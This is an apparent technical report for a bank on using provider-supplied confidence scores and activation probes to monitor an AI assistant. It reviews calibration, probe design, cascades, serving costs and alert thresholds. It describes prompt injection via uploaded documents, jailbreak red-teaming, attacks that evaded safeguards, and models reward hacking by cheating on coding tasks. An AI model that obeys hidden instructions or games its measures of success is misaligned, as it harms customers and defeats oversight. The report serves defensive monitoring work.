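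*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, using the length-normalised probability of each answer to separate right answers from wrong ones on 500 ordinary trivia questions. The AUC was 0.752 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.761 for Pythia-6.9B, but only 0.575 for a model with 160 million parameters. This measure also outperformed activation probes on every model from 410 million parameters up. An AUC of about 0.75 means the wrong answer ranks higher in roughly a quarter of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer. That is good enough for deciding which answers staff should read first, but much too weak for approving answers automatically.

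Mason and Anand also repeated their test on five larger or newer models through a commercial interface that returned only the top five probabilities. Entropy computed from those five still separated the two kinds of question, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.88. Peak entropy worked better than mean entropy for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. The questions that produced high entropy were largely the same across the original four models (a rank correlation of 0.762), but much less so across these five (0.36). The top five probabilities therefore appear to be enough in some cases, but a deployer can't assume that the choice of mean or peak entropy, or the cut-off, will carry over from one model to another.

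### Where confident wording misleads

Invented citations were the clearest failure. A model can produce a citation such as "Smith et al., 2024" with low entropy because it only has to follow a familiar format. Recalling a real paper involves more uncertainty, so a rule that flags high entropy sends checkers to the genuine citations first. A citation lookup avoids this problem. In the experiment, adding one improved accuracy at the two larger budgets but slightly lowered it at the smallest.

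Models also make confident errors outside citations. *HACK* (2025) studied cases where models gave a wrong answer even though they had learned the right one. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that in one setting, about 20% of a Mistral model's hallucinations had a certainty above the threshold of 0.5. If the bank's staff read only the low-confidence answers, they would miss errors like these.

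Refusals cause the opposite problem, because a stock phrase such as "I don't have that information" has low entropy. Mason and Anand note that entropy can't distinguish it from a confident correct answer. As models learn to decline more of the questions they can't answer, low entropy will become a weaker sign that they have answered. The bank should therefore set refusals aside before it computes any confidence figure. This looks feasible even with limited access. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) found that the first token's probabilities clearly separated boilerplate replies from others, including for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose interfaces returned probabilities for only the top 20 tokens.

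Token probabilities also measure confidence in wording, which can differ from confidence in a claim. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If it gave these openings probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy of the first token would be 1.03 nats. This would set off an entropy alarm even though all three answers name the same city.

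Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence in the claim by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning, and taking the largest group's share of the answers. This is close to semantic entropy, which the bank can already compute from ordinary replies. A provider could do the sampling more cheaply on its own hardware, though, and send only the share.

### What post-training and reasoning do to confidence

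The same researchers ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to find out when this kind of confidence is calibrated. *Base models*, which are trained only to predict the next token of existing text, were very well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones. The proposed explanation is that training tends to correct miscalibration because doing so is an easy way to reduce prediction error. For example, if a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its error by shifting some of that probability to other answers.

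Customers rarely use base models. Providers first put the models through *post-training*, which teaches them to follow instructions and often rewards responses that people prefer. Post-trained models in the evaluations were often miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version further trained on example responses were fairly well calibrated, but a version then trained on preferences between pairs of responses was significantly miscalibrated. Mason and Anand argue that under standard training a model's entropy cannot change independently of its correctness, but these results suggest that preference training, which is also standard, can change entropy independently of correctness.

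Token probabilities may still rank answers correctly when they are poorly calibrated. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports that post-training often degrades calibration, but that the answer's token probabilities still separate sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. Temperature scaling can help in that case because it corrects the probabilities and preserves their order.

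Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering. Suppose the bank's assistant works through the loan terms for 2,000 hidden tokens, concludes that no fee applies and then writes "No fee applies". The visible "No" will have a probability close to 1 because the conclusion is already in the text the model is continuing. That probability is evidence that the model reported its conclusion faithfully, but little evidence that the conclusion is right. *TERMINATOR* (2026) found that token confidence consistently spikes when the final answer first appears in a model's reasoning. The informative tokens may therefore be in the reasoning that providers hide. OpenAI avoids the problem on its GPT-6 models by offering logprobs only when reasoning is off.

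Averaging token confidence across a reasoning trace doesn't solve this, at least in a small model. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested DeepConf, which averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each trace by its lowest average. A model with 1.5 billion parameters produced 16 traces for each of 500 maths problems. When Mallappa compared right and wrong traces for the same problem, the score had an AUC of 0.585 on competition problems and 0.625 on school problems. Ranking the traces from shortest to longest gave 0.715 and 0.636. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score was no better than chance on either set.

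The explanation is statistical. Token confidence drifts slowly, so a longer trace has more chances to reach a low average. Mallappa checked this within single traces of competition problems. As a trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest average fell by 0.74, but shuffling the tokens reduced the fall to 0.15. A provider that reported this score as confidence would therefore largely be reporting the length of the trace. However, the test compared traces for the same problem, so token confidence could still help to tell hard problems from easy ones.

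Confidence can also mean two things for a reasoning model. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which should match how often the model solves that question, from confidence afterwards, which should match whether this particular answer is right. A model that solves a question six times in ten should report 0.6 before it starts. After it finishes, it should report a higher figure on the six correct attempts and a lower one on the other four. If a provider calibrates one figure and publishes it as the other, the numbers will be wrong even though the calibration method is sound.

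Longer reasoning can also make models' stated confidence less reliable. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict how confident experts were in statements about climate science. Its overconfidence rose from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found the same tendency in reasoning models generally, especially on tasks where more reasoning did not improve accuracy. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the first few tokens of a reasoning trace commit the model to a line of thought, which it then elaborates without correcting. But *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) added a reward for calibration to the training of reasoning models, and their calibration improved even on kinds of task that the training had not covered.

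Asking some of the newest models for a confidence figure may work better than using their token probabilities. Hsiao compared the two methods on GPT models that graded summaries. In the GPT-5 generation, stated confidence performed better than a logprob-based score on criteria where human graders disagreed, whereas the reverse was true for older models. The prompt affected the result. It warned the model that it had been overconfident in the past and made it argue for both verdicts before choosing.

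Mason and Anand found the reverse in their four small models, whose stated confidence was higher when they made things up, with AUCs of 0.28 to 0.36. The two results come from different models, tasks and prompts, so they aren't strictly in conflict, but they weaken the case for demanding token probabilities from a provider of the latest models. The bank should first test a carefully worded request for stated confidence on its own questions, which it can do immediately without anyone's permission.

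### What the provider has to specify

If the bank still wants token probabilities, the provider has to decide whether to send raw or calibrated figures and label which it sends, because a bare "confidence: 0.87" doesn't show which it is. Raw logprobs are the better default for a deployer that can check a few hundred answers, since it can use them to fit a calibration temperature to its own questions. They should reflect the model's original probabilities, at a sampling temperature of 1 and without rescaling over the tokens shown. A calibrated figure suits a deployer that can't do this checking, but its reliability depends on the provider's test questions. It also discloses less about the model's weights than raw logprobs do.

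The provider also has to say which tokens the figure covers. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) computes confidence over the first or last few tokens of a response, or over a fixed percentage of it. Two providers could both report a "mean logprob" but calculate it over different parts of the response. The documentation should state whether the figure includes hidden reasoning, control tokens, refusals and the inputs to tool calls. For the bank, the probability of the payee's name in a transfer is more useful than an average over a paragraph of polite text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that models working as agents sometimes take actions they gave a very low probability, and that standard calibration measures don't detect them.

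Support for logprobs varies between one provider's models, so the documentation has to cover each model separately. Calibration also has to be specific to each version, because any further training can shift the probabilities. A fixed version name does not guarantee that the model stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across seven providers, none of them at OpenAI. When they asked four of the providers about earlier cases, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Logprobs also fluctuate slightly between identical requests even when the model hasn't changed, so the provider should state how much variation is normal.

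Calibration can fail with a new kind of user, just as it can with a new model. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models*, studied risk estimates for image generators and showed that errors in the estimated probabilities can change which action a policy triggers when a case is close to the threshold. Fitting the correction on several kinds of prompt together made it more reliable on held-out cases. They don't claim that a correction fitted on standard prompts alone would work on disguised ones. Likewise, a provider that calibrates on trivia questions has no good grounds for claiming that its figures hold for questions about loan terms.

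For that reason the provider should publish the *reference set*, meaning the questions it calibrated on, the rule for marking an answer right, and the accuracy and number of answers in each confidence bin. It would need new questions for each model version, since published ones can end up in later training data. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI had included some in its report on GPT-4.

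Estimating a bin's accuracy precisely takes many checked answers. If 70 of 100 answers in a bin are right, the true rate could plausibly be from about 61% to 79%. Narrowing that range to three percentage points either way takes about 900 checked answers per bin, so a bank that wants this precision in five confidence bins would have to check about 4,500.

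## Producing a risk score from activations

Calibrated token probabilities would not help the bank detect an instruction hidden in an uploaded document, because the assistant may obey it while assigning a probability close to 1 to every token of the resulting transfer. The bank needs an activation-based risk score to catch this kind of failure, and in 2026 several developers published detailed accounts of how they produce one.

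### Defining the harm and labelling examples

Building a probe starts with a written definition of the harm, because the probe learns whatever distinction its labels make. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI describe a probe that detects attempts to use the company's model Beam for hacking. Their policy always treats purely defensive work, such as writing a patch, as harmless and purely offensive work, such as stealing passwords, as harmful. Dual-use work, such as scanning a network, counts as harmful only if its purpose is malicious.

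A probe can't learn that boundary from obvious cases alone, so developers also collect *hard negatives*, which are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. One hard negative in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. For the bank, a hard negative might be an uploaded contract that contains an instruction to pay within 30 days. The assistant does nothing wrong by summarising that contract.

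Someone then has to label the examples, either as whole conversations or in parts. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each conversation into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and work through a fixed set of policy questions about each one. A chunk got a label only if all the plausible answers led to the same verdict. The training set had 52,387 conversations with about 1.04 million labelled chunks. The researchers also left the ambiguous chunks out of their tests, so their published error rates omit some of the hardest cases.

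Labelling each chunk takes more work, but it makes a probe better at finding harmful requests within a conversation. In a matched comparison, Alfano and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on chunk labels and on a single label per conversation. They scored both by AUC over false alarm rates up to 10%, rescaled so that chance is 0.5. The probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.90 at picking out harmful requests within conversations, while the other scored 0.64. The two probes did about equally well at picking out harmful conversations as a whole, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 respectively. A single label per conversation is therefore enough for a weekly list of suspicious sessions, but a gateway deciding whether to release a particular transfer needs a probe trained on chunk labels.

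A risk score can be produced without labelled examples, but it is less accurate. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected individual neurons in open models according to what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

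### Recording activations and training the probe

The provider next runs every example through the model and saves the activations from one or more layers. No general rule exists for choosing the layers. In the small models that Roy and colleagues tested for false answers, the best layer was 9% of the way up GPT-2 Small and 85% of the way up Qwen2.5-7B. Kramár and colleagues used one layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Alfano and colleagues tried three layers of Beam and kept one, which gives 5,120 numbers per token. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) joined the activations from all layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and found that using fewer layers let more attacks through.

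For the activation x_t at token t, a linear probe computes

z_t = w · x_t + b, and p_t = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_t)).

Here w holds the learned coefficients and b is a constant. The result z_t is the probe's own logit for "harmful", and p_t is the score. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with coefficients (1.5, 0.5, −2) and a constant of −0.5. Then z = 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, and the score is 0.73.

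Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p for a harmful example and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. The score of 0.73 gives a penalty of 0.31 if the example is harmful and 1.31 if it is harmless.

A probe takes very little compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues' method for estimating compute gives about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on all layers of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

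### Combining token scores into one

The probe now produces a score at every token, but a deployer wants one for the request or response. Suppose a text has twelve tokens, and the probe gives them these logits:

−3, −2, −3, −3, 4, 5, 4, −3, −3, −2, −3, −3

The three high values in the middle mark a harmful passage. The average of all twelve values is −1, which converts to a score of 0.27, so a threshold of 0.5 would let the text through. If the same passage were in a text of 100 tokens, with the 88 added tokens also at −3, the average would fall to −2.76 and the score to 0.06. The maximum is 5 in both cases, which converts to a score of 0.99.

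Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, because a single stray token can produce a high score. A harmless text with eleven tokens at −3 and one at 5 would also score 0.99. A common compromise is to average the token values in each short window and take the highest average. With windows of three tokens, the harmful text scores 0.99 and the harmless one scores 0.42.

Cunningham and colleagues average over 16 tokens during training. They had only one label per exchange, which created a further problem. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one goes on to become harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. To avoid this, they weight the penalty at each token by

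w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ),

where z_t is the averaged logit and τ sets how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. In the twelve-token example, without the averaging and with τ = 1, the three harmful tokens would carry 99.8% of the weight. The probe can then score the opening as harmless almost without penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange also gets a heavy weight, which is useful because a single alarm can cut off an entire reply.

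More elaborate probes learn how to combine the tokens. An *attention probe* takes a weighted average across tokens and learns from the activations how much weight to give each one. Kramár and colleagues' *MultiMax* probe scores each token under several rules and adds up the highest score from each rule. Alfano and colleagues built a probe of about 350,000 parameters using a small recurrent network, which updates a memory of 128 numbers at every token, so a score late in a conversation can reflect what the user said earlier.

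### Long inputs in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well these choices work on the kind of traffic a commercial model receives. Their probes checked prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests to help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations of several turns, but deliberately tested them on different data, including prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. They built these long prompts by placing a request before, after or between large collections of computer code, and made harmless versions in a similar way.

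They summarised the results as a weighted average of nine error rates. Since attacks are very rare in real traffic, the weights count a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Some of the results were:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
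| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

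The plain average missed almost every long attack, as expected from the made-up example. Taking the highest moving average fixed that but flagged about one in seven of the long harmless prompts. The ordinary attention probe also failed, because its weights were spread over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Restricting each weighted average to a window of ten tokens and taking the highest result reduced the share of attacks missed to 3.0%. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches automatically for better programs, found a probe with similar results.

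Training on long prompts also worked, but it made training cost 22 times as much. A single layer's activations contain 5,120 numbers per token, or about 5 billion for a million-token prompt, and the full set of activations did not fit in the memory of the researchers' accelerators. The windowed probe was nearly as accurate after training only on short prompts.

A probe's architecture affected its error much more than its random starting point did. The researchers trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. This lowered the weighted error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the linear average to the best architecture lowered it by about 3.9.

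The paper's text says one variant of the windowed probe outperformed every language model, but its results table gives that variant an error of 2.50%, higher than those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The error bars are wide, so "about as accurate" is a safer reading. On multi-turn attacks, the probes were clearly worse than Flash and missed about a quarter or more of the attacks unless they also raised many more false alarms. A bank whose customers have long conversations with the assistant would want to see the multi-turn results separately, because a single accuracy figure would hide them.

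Google has since deployed probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues report that these findings informed the deployment. The error rates come from the test sets, not live traffic.

### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

A probe can be a cheap first check. In a *cascade*, the provider sets two thresholds for the probe's score. It accepts the probe's verdict when the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends the text to a language model when the score is in between. In the Gemini study, a cascade that passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The probe alone cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as the language model.

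Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that did better than Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. This must be a different setting, because sending 8% of prompts to Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as using Flash alone if those prompts are of average length. The confidence intervals of most settings overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

Anthropic's cascade protects Claude against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model generates its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, a small language model trained for the task, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two logits:

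z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's original version. Some of those queries may have been real attempts at misuse, so the system would have refused at most 0.05% of all queries by mistake.

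The miss rate is harder to measure because nobody knows how much misuse went unnoticed in real traffic. Anthropic instead paid people to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, and none that worked on all eight. That is 0.005 successes per thousand attempts. A comparable cascade without probes had five successes in 569,000 attempts, or 0.009 per thousand, but these successes are too few to show that the probe made the system safer.

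However, the system with the probe needed only about one-eighth of the computation of the cascade without one, and one-fortieth of what it took to run a single large classifier on everything. According to Anthropic, the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. In earlier work described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in 2025, a method that added only one layer's worth of computation slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25%.

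### Finding the harmful step in an agent's work

Prompts and single exchanges are short compared with the work of the bank's assistant, which calls tools and may take dozens of steps, only one of them harmful. Alfano and colleagues built their Iris Cyber Probe for this kind of work. They set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, then tested it on 6,282 new conversations.

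The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks, but it also flagged 5.4% of the harmless conversations and 10.8% of the harmless chunks. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, it detected only 65.0% of harmful chunks. Even a 1% rate can leave staff reviewing mostly false alarms when real misuse is rare.

A text monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 found 72.7% of harmful chunks at the looser setting, while flagging 7.2% of harmless ones. This comparison favours the probe, which had learned from a million labels that a language model produced through a long series of questions. The same model produced the test labels in the same way. Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per chunk. The two were almost level at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, with 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3. On isolated requests from a public benchmark,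 the language models did better at low false alarm rates.

Many of the probe's apparent false alarms came from conversations that did contain harm. It flagged 21.0% of the chunks labeled harmless in those conversations, compared with 0.8% in wholly harmless conversations. When the researchers read some of these chunks, many seemed harmful, so some of the apparent errors were probably labeling mistakes.

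For a gateway, the timing of the alert matters as much as the detection rate. The probe first alerted during or before the first harmful chunk in 66% of the 2,828 harmful conversations, alerted later in 28%, and never alerted in 6%. If the first harmful step is the transfer itself, an alert two steps later can't stop it and only helps with the investigation.

The researchers also replayed recorded attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards. The share of attempts that succeeded without an alert fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe. Determined attackers can lower a probe's accuracy, so a provider should treat figures from recorded attacks as a best case.

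### Probes for a model that cheats

The risk can also come from the model itself. *Reward hacking* is behaviour in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task, for example by copying a remembered solution when its instructions say to work one out. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting models' internals, describes probes for this behaviour in open models in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). It averaged the activations for each of two groups of simple made-up coding examples and used the difference between the averages as a direction. It then checked which passages of ordinary internet text activated that direction most strongly. One was about computers built to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use, which suggests that the direction represents more than a quirk of the coding examples.

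Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts across three models and three benchmarks. These rates measure how often the models cheated, not how often the probes were wrong. When cheating is this common, accuracy alone is a poor measure of a probe, because a detector that labeled every attempt as cheating would be right 96% of the time on the benchmark with the highest rate. A provider offering such a score should therefore report missed cases and false alarms separately.

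According to Goodfire, the probes catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss, and they work well on data outside their training set. If that holds for commercial models, a deployer could learn that an agent may not have fixed the software even though the tests pass. It could find some of these cases itself by running tests the agent has never seen.

### What activations add to cheaper signals

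Providers already compute token probabilities, so a probe is worth the extra engineering only if it improves on them. For detecting false answers, the evidence from small models is discouraging. In a trivia test by Roy and colleagues, answer probabilities beat probes on all but the two smallest models. The probe's AUC was 0.671 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.660 for Pythia-6.9B, which was 0.08 and 0.10 lower than the AUC for answer probabilities. The paper's summary gives a gap of up to 0.157, but the largest gap in its results table is 0.101.

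The probes were trained and tested on only 500 questions per model, and the models were far smaller than those banks buy. A better-trained probe on a larger model might well do better. Until someone shows this, a provider has little reason to build a probe to detect false answers if it can send token probabilities instead.

However, a probe can produce a score before the reply begins, because the model has already computed activations for the whole prompt. Confidence in an answer can only be measured once there is an answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC before the reply was 0.630, which is weak, but the bank could use such a score to decide when to look up the loan terms before answering. Roy and colleagues found that the signal was significantly stronger before the reply than a few tokens into it in two of seven models, but only one of these differences remained significant after they corrected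 for the number of tests.

The study also tested whether adding the direction a probe had found to a model's activations would correct its answers. It did not correct any wrong answers across seven models and six strengths. The test changed only one layer at one position, so other methods may work. For now, a provider should treat a high score as a reason to hold a reply, look something up or ask a person.

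When the risk is misuse or a hidden instruction, the cheaper alternative to a probe is a text classifier that the deployer runs itself. Cunningham and colleagues provide the best evidence that adding a probe still improves detection. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people attacking the system, their probe missed only slightly more attacks than a small language model trained for the task. Averaging the two scores worked much better than using either alone and also beat a combination of two text classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's than the text classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and the text classifier made more independent mistakes.

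The researchers chose the weights in these combinations on the same data they tested them on, which slightly inflates the results. They also found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests. Both are reasons to send a probe's score as a supplement to text checks. A bank that already screens uploaded documents with its own classifier would gain more from the provider's probe than from a second classifier that reads the same text.

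### Running the probe while the model writes

Commercial serving software processes many customers' requests in one pass through the model, and the mix changes at every step. To run a probe, the provider has to work out each time which activation belongs to which request. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that does this for vLLM, a widely used serving program. The library also checks that the probe receives the same kind of activation in service as it did in training. The two can differ because, in some models, the obvious place to read from in vLLM holds only part of the activation.

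The provider can read activations in two ways. An *inline* probe runs as part of generation and can stop the request before the model writes much more. An *asynchronous* probe takes activations from a queue and scores them separately, so the reply doesn't wait for the score, but the alert may come too late to prevent anything. The bank would want an inline probe on anything that can move money and could use asynchronous ones for its compliance log.

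Inline probes delay each token by roughly the number of activations they read, multiplied by the time needed to copy and score each one. In Khatri's test on a laptop, eight small neural-network probes at about 0.16 milliseconds each added 1.28 milliseconds per token, which was 2.7% of the time GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took to produce a token. The same delay would be a larger share on the processors that run commercial models, which produce each token much faster, and Khatri makes no claim about overhead on them.

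Alfano and colleagues did measure it on such hardware. They ran Beam on four graphics processors with 64 simultaneous users and released each token only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the four processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe ran on a separate fifth processor, output fell by only 0.6%, but the provider had to pay for 25% more hardware. Scheduling the probe and waiting for its result add overhead, even if its arithmetic takes almost no compute.

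An inline probe also needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when it exceeds the limit or crashes. A system that *fails open* lets the reply continue, and one that *fails closed* stops it. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed where unchecked output would be worse than an interrupted reply. In one sample configuration, the system stops the request if a probe for toxic language takes longer than 250 milliseconds.

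If a probe fails five times in a row, Undercurrent switches it to a simpler mode, logs a warning and sends a flag. That mode has no time limit, so a slow probe could hold up replies indefinitely. In vLLM, waiting for one request's probe delays every other request in the same batch. A stop command also takes effect at least one token late. The extra token does no harm if the bank's gateway waits for a complete tool call before acting on it.

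Failures of asynchronous probes are harder to notice. Khatri tested one that took about twice as long per token as the model. When the queue could discard activations, the model kept its normal speed, but about half of the activations never reached the probe. When the queue kept every activation, the model ran at less than half its normal speed.

A deployer needs to know whether a low score means that the probe found nothing or that it processed only half the text. The provider should send a status with every score, showing whether the probe finished, timed out or skipped some tokens. A bank's gateway could then let balance enquiries through without a score but hold any transfer that lacks one.

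### A provider's definition or a customer's own labels

All of these systems except Goodfire's look for harms that the developer chose and defined. That makes sense for weapons or hacking, where few customers could assemble a million labelled examples and one definition should apply to everyone. It works less well for failures specific to one product. For example, every imperative sentence in a mortgage contract might raise a provider's general score for hidden instructions.

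Even a good general score can flag harmless conversations at different rates depending on the source of the data. At the looser setting, the Iris Cyber Probe flagged 2.5% of harmless conversations from its synthetic test data and 6.9% of those from deployment. The figure was 19.3% on data from one outside supplier, though with a large margin of error. A bank that relies on a provider's score needs some labelled examples of its own just to find out which of these sources its data resembles.

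With those labels, the provider could also train a probe for the bank. The bank would send examples of documents in which the assistant should and should not have acted on what it read. The provider would record the activations, fit the probe and return only scores. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a similar project, in which the two companies built probes to find personal data in text handled by Rakuten's AI agents. These probes took features rather than raw activations as input. They did about as well as a language model acting as judge, at far lower cost, and generalized from synthetic training examples to real data much better than other probes.

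Training a probe takes little effort. Khatri used 2,000 labelled examples to train linear probes that detect toxic comments, and each took about four minutes on a laptop. The probes reached AUCs of 0.82 to 0.85 on a small test set. Scores this accurate could help the bank decide which conversations staff should read, but would be wrong too often to use for blocking payments. A customer with limited data also doesn't need a complex probe. Alfano and colleagues' recurrent probe did no better than a simple one with 10,000 labelled chunks, and outperformed it only with more data.

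Most of the work is labelling and upkeep. A probe fits only the model it was trained on and can become less reliable when that model is trained further, so the provider has to refit every customer's probe for each new version. The bank should keep its labelled examples for refitting and withhold some from the provider, so that each new probe can be tested on cases it was not trained on. Alfano and colleagues hope to build probes that a customer can direct with a written description, which would remove much of this work, but their current probe has a fixed policy.

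To detect the hidden instruction, the bank could start with the provider's general score and add a few hundred of its own contracts and payslips as hard negatives. Asking for a separate probe would be reasonable only if the general probe still flagged ordinary payment terms as an attack.

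## Setting thresholds on a score from someone else's model

Suppose the bank's assistant reads a customer's contract and proposes a transfer, and the provider attaches a risk score of 0.83 to the proposal. The bank has to choose a threshold above which its gateway acts. The right threshold depends on how rare the harm is, how serious mistakes would be, and how closely the bank's traffic resembles the provider's test data.

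### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a probe detects 90% of harmful requests (its *recall*) and flags 0.1% of harmless ones (its *false positive rate*). If 100 of a million requests are harmful, the probe raises 90 true alarms, plus about 1,000 false ones from the 999,900 harmless requests. Only about 8% of the alarms are real, a share known as the probe's *precision*.

Checking each alarm a second time can greatly improve precision. If the second check keeps 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, about 86 true and 20 false alarms remain, and precision rises to about 81%. But the system then misses 14 or 15 harmful requests, compared with 10 for the probe alone.

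The 2% rate has to hold for the probe's false alarms, which are harder to judge than ordinary traffic because one detector has already misclassified them. If the second check kept 30% of them, precision would be 22%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, gives some reason for caution. It calculates precision for a setting where 8% of cases are harmful, the same share as among the cases the probe flags in this example. No model caught at least 75% of the harmful cases with a precision of at least 70%. The task is different, but the second check would have to comfortably exceed both figures.

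*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured the base-rate effect. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, but when 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision was 11.7% when the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they resembled attacks. A provider that quotes a precision figure should therefore state how common harm was in the test and how difficult the harmless cases were.

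Reasoning before answering can make a language model a worse second check when few false positives are allowed. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that reasoning improved overall accuracy at detecting unsafe text, but cut one classifier's recall from 40.0% to 13.8% at a false positive rate of 1%. The bank should compare candidates on alarms from the provider's probe, at the low false positive rate it plans to use.

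### Turning costs into a threshold

If p is the probability that a request is harmful, letting it through costs p × c_FN on average, where c_FN is the cost of a miss. Holding it costs (1 − p) × c_FP, where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Holding is cheaper when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Aldridge and Krawciw apply this rule to a simulated fraud system. They assume a wrongly declined payment costs one-tenth as much as a missed fraud, so the system declines any payment with a fraud probability above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If a missed hidden instruction costs the bank $2,000 on average and a false alarm costs $10, the bank should hold a transfer once the probability of harm passes 0.5%.

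The rule needs a probability calibrated for the bank's own traffic, which a probe's score usually isn't. Suppose the provider calibrated its probe on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 in that set. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful at the bank, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. Even this correction assumes that harmful requests have the same distribution of scores at the bank as in the calibration set, and that harmless requests do too.

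If the bank doesn't have a reliable probability, it can estimate recall and the false positive rate at a few candidate thresholds and compare total costs. The table uses invented rates for a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and assumes each false alarm costs $10.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Total cost if a miss costs $200 | If it costs $2,000 | If it costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
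| High | 70% | 0.01% | $7,000 | $61,000 | $601,000 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | $12,000 | $30,000 | $210,000 |
| Low | 97% | 1% | $100,600 | $106,000 | $160,000 |

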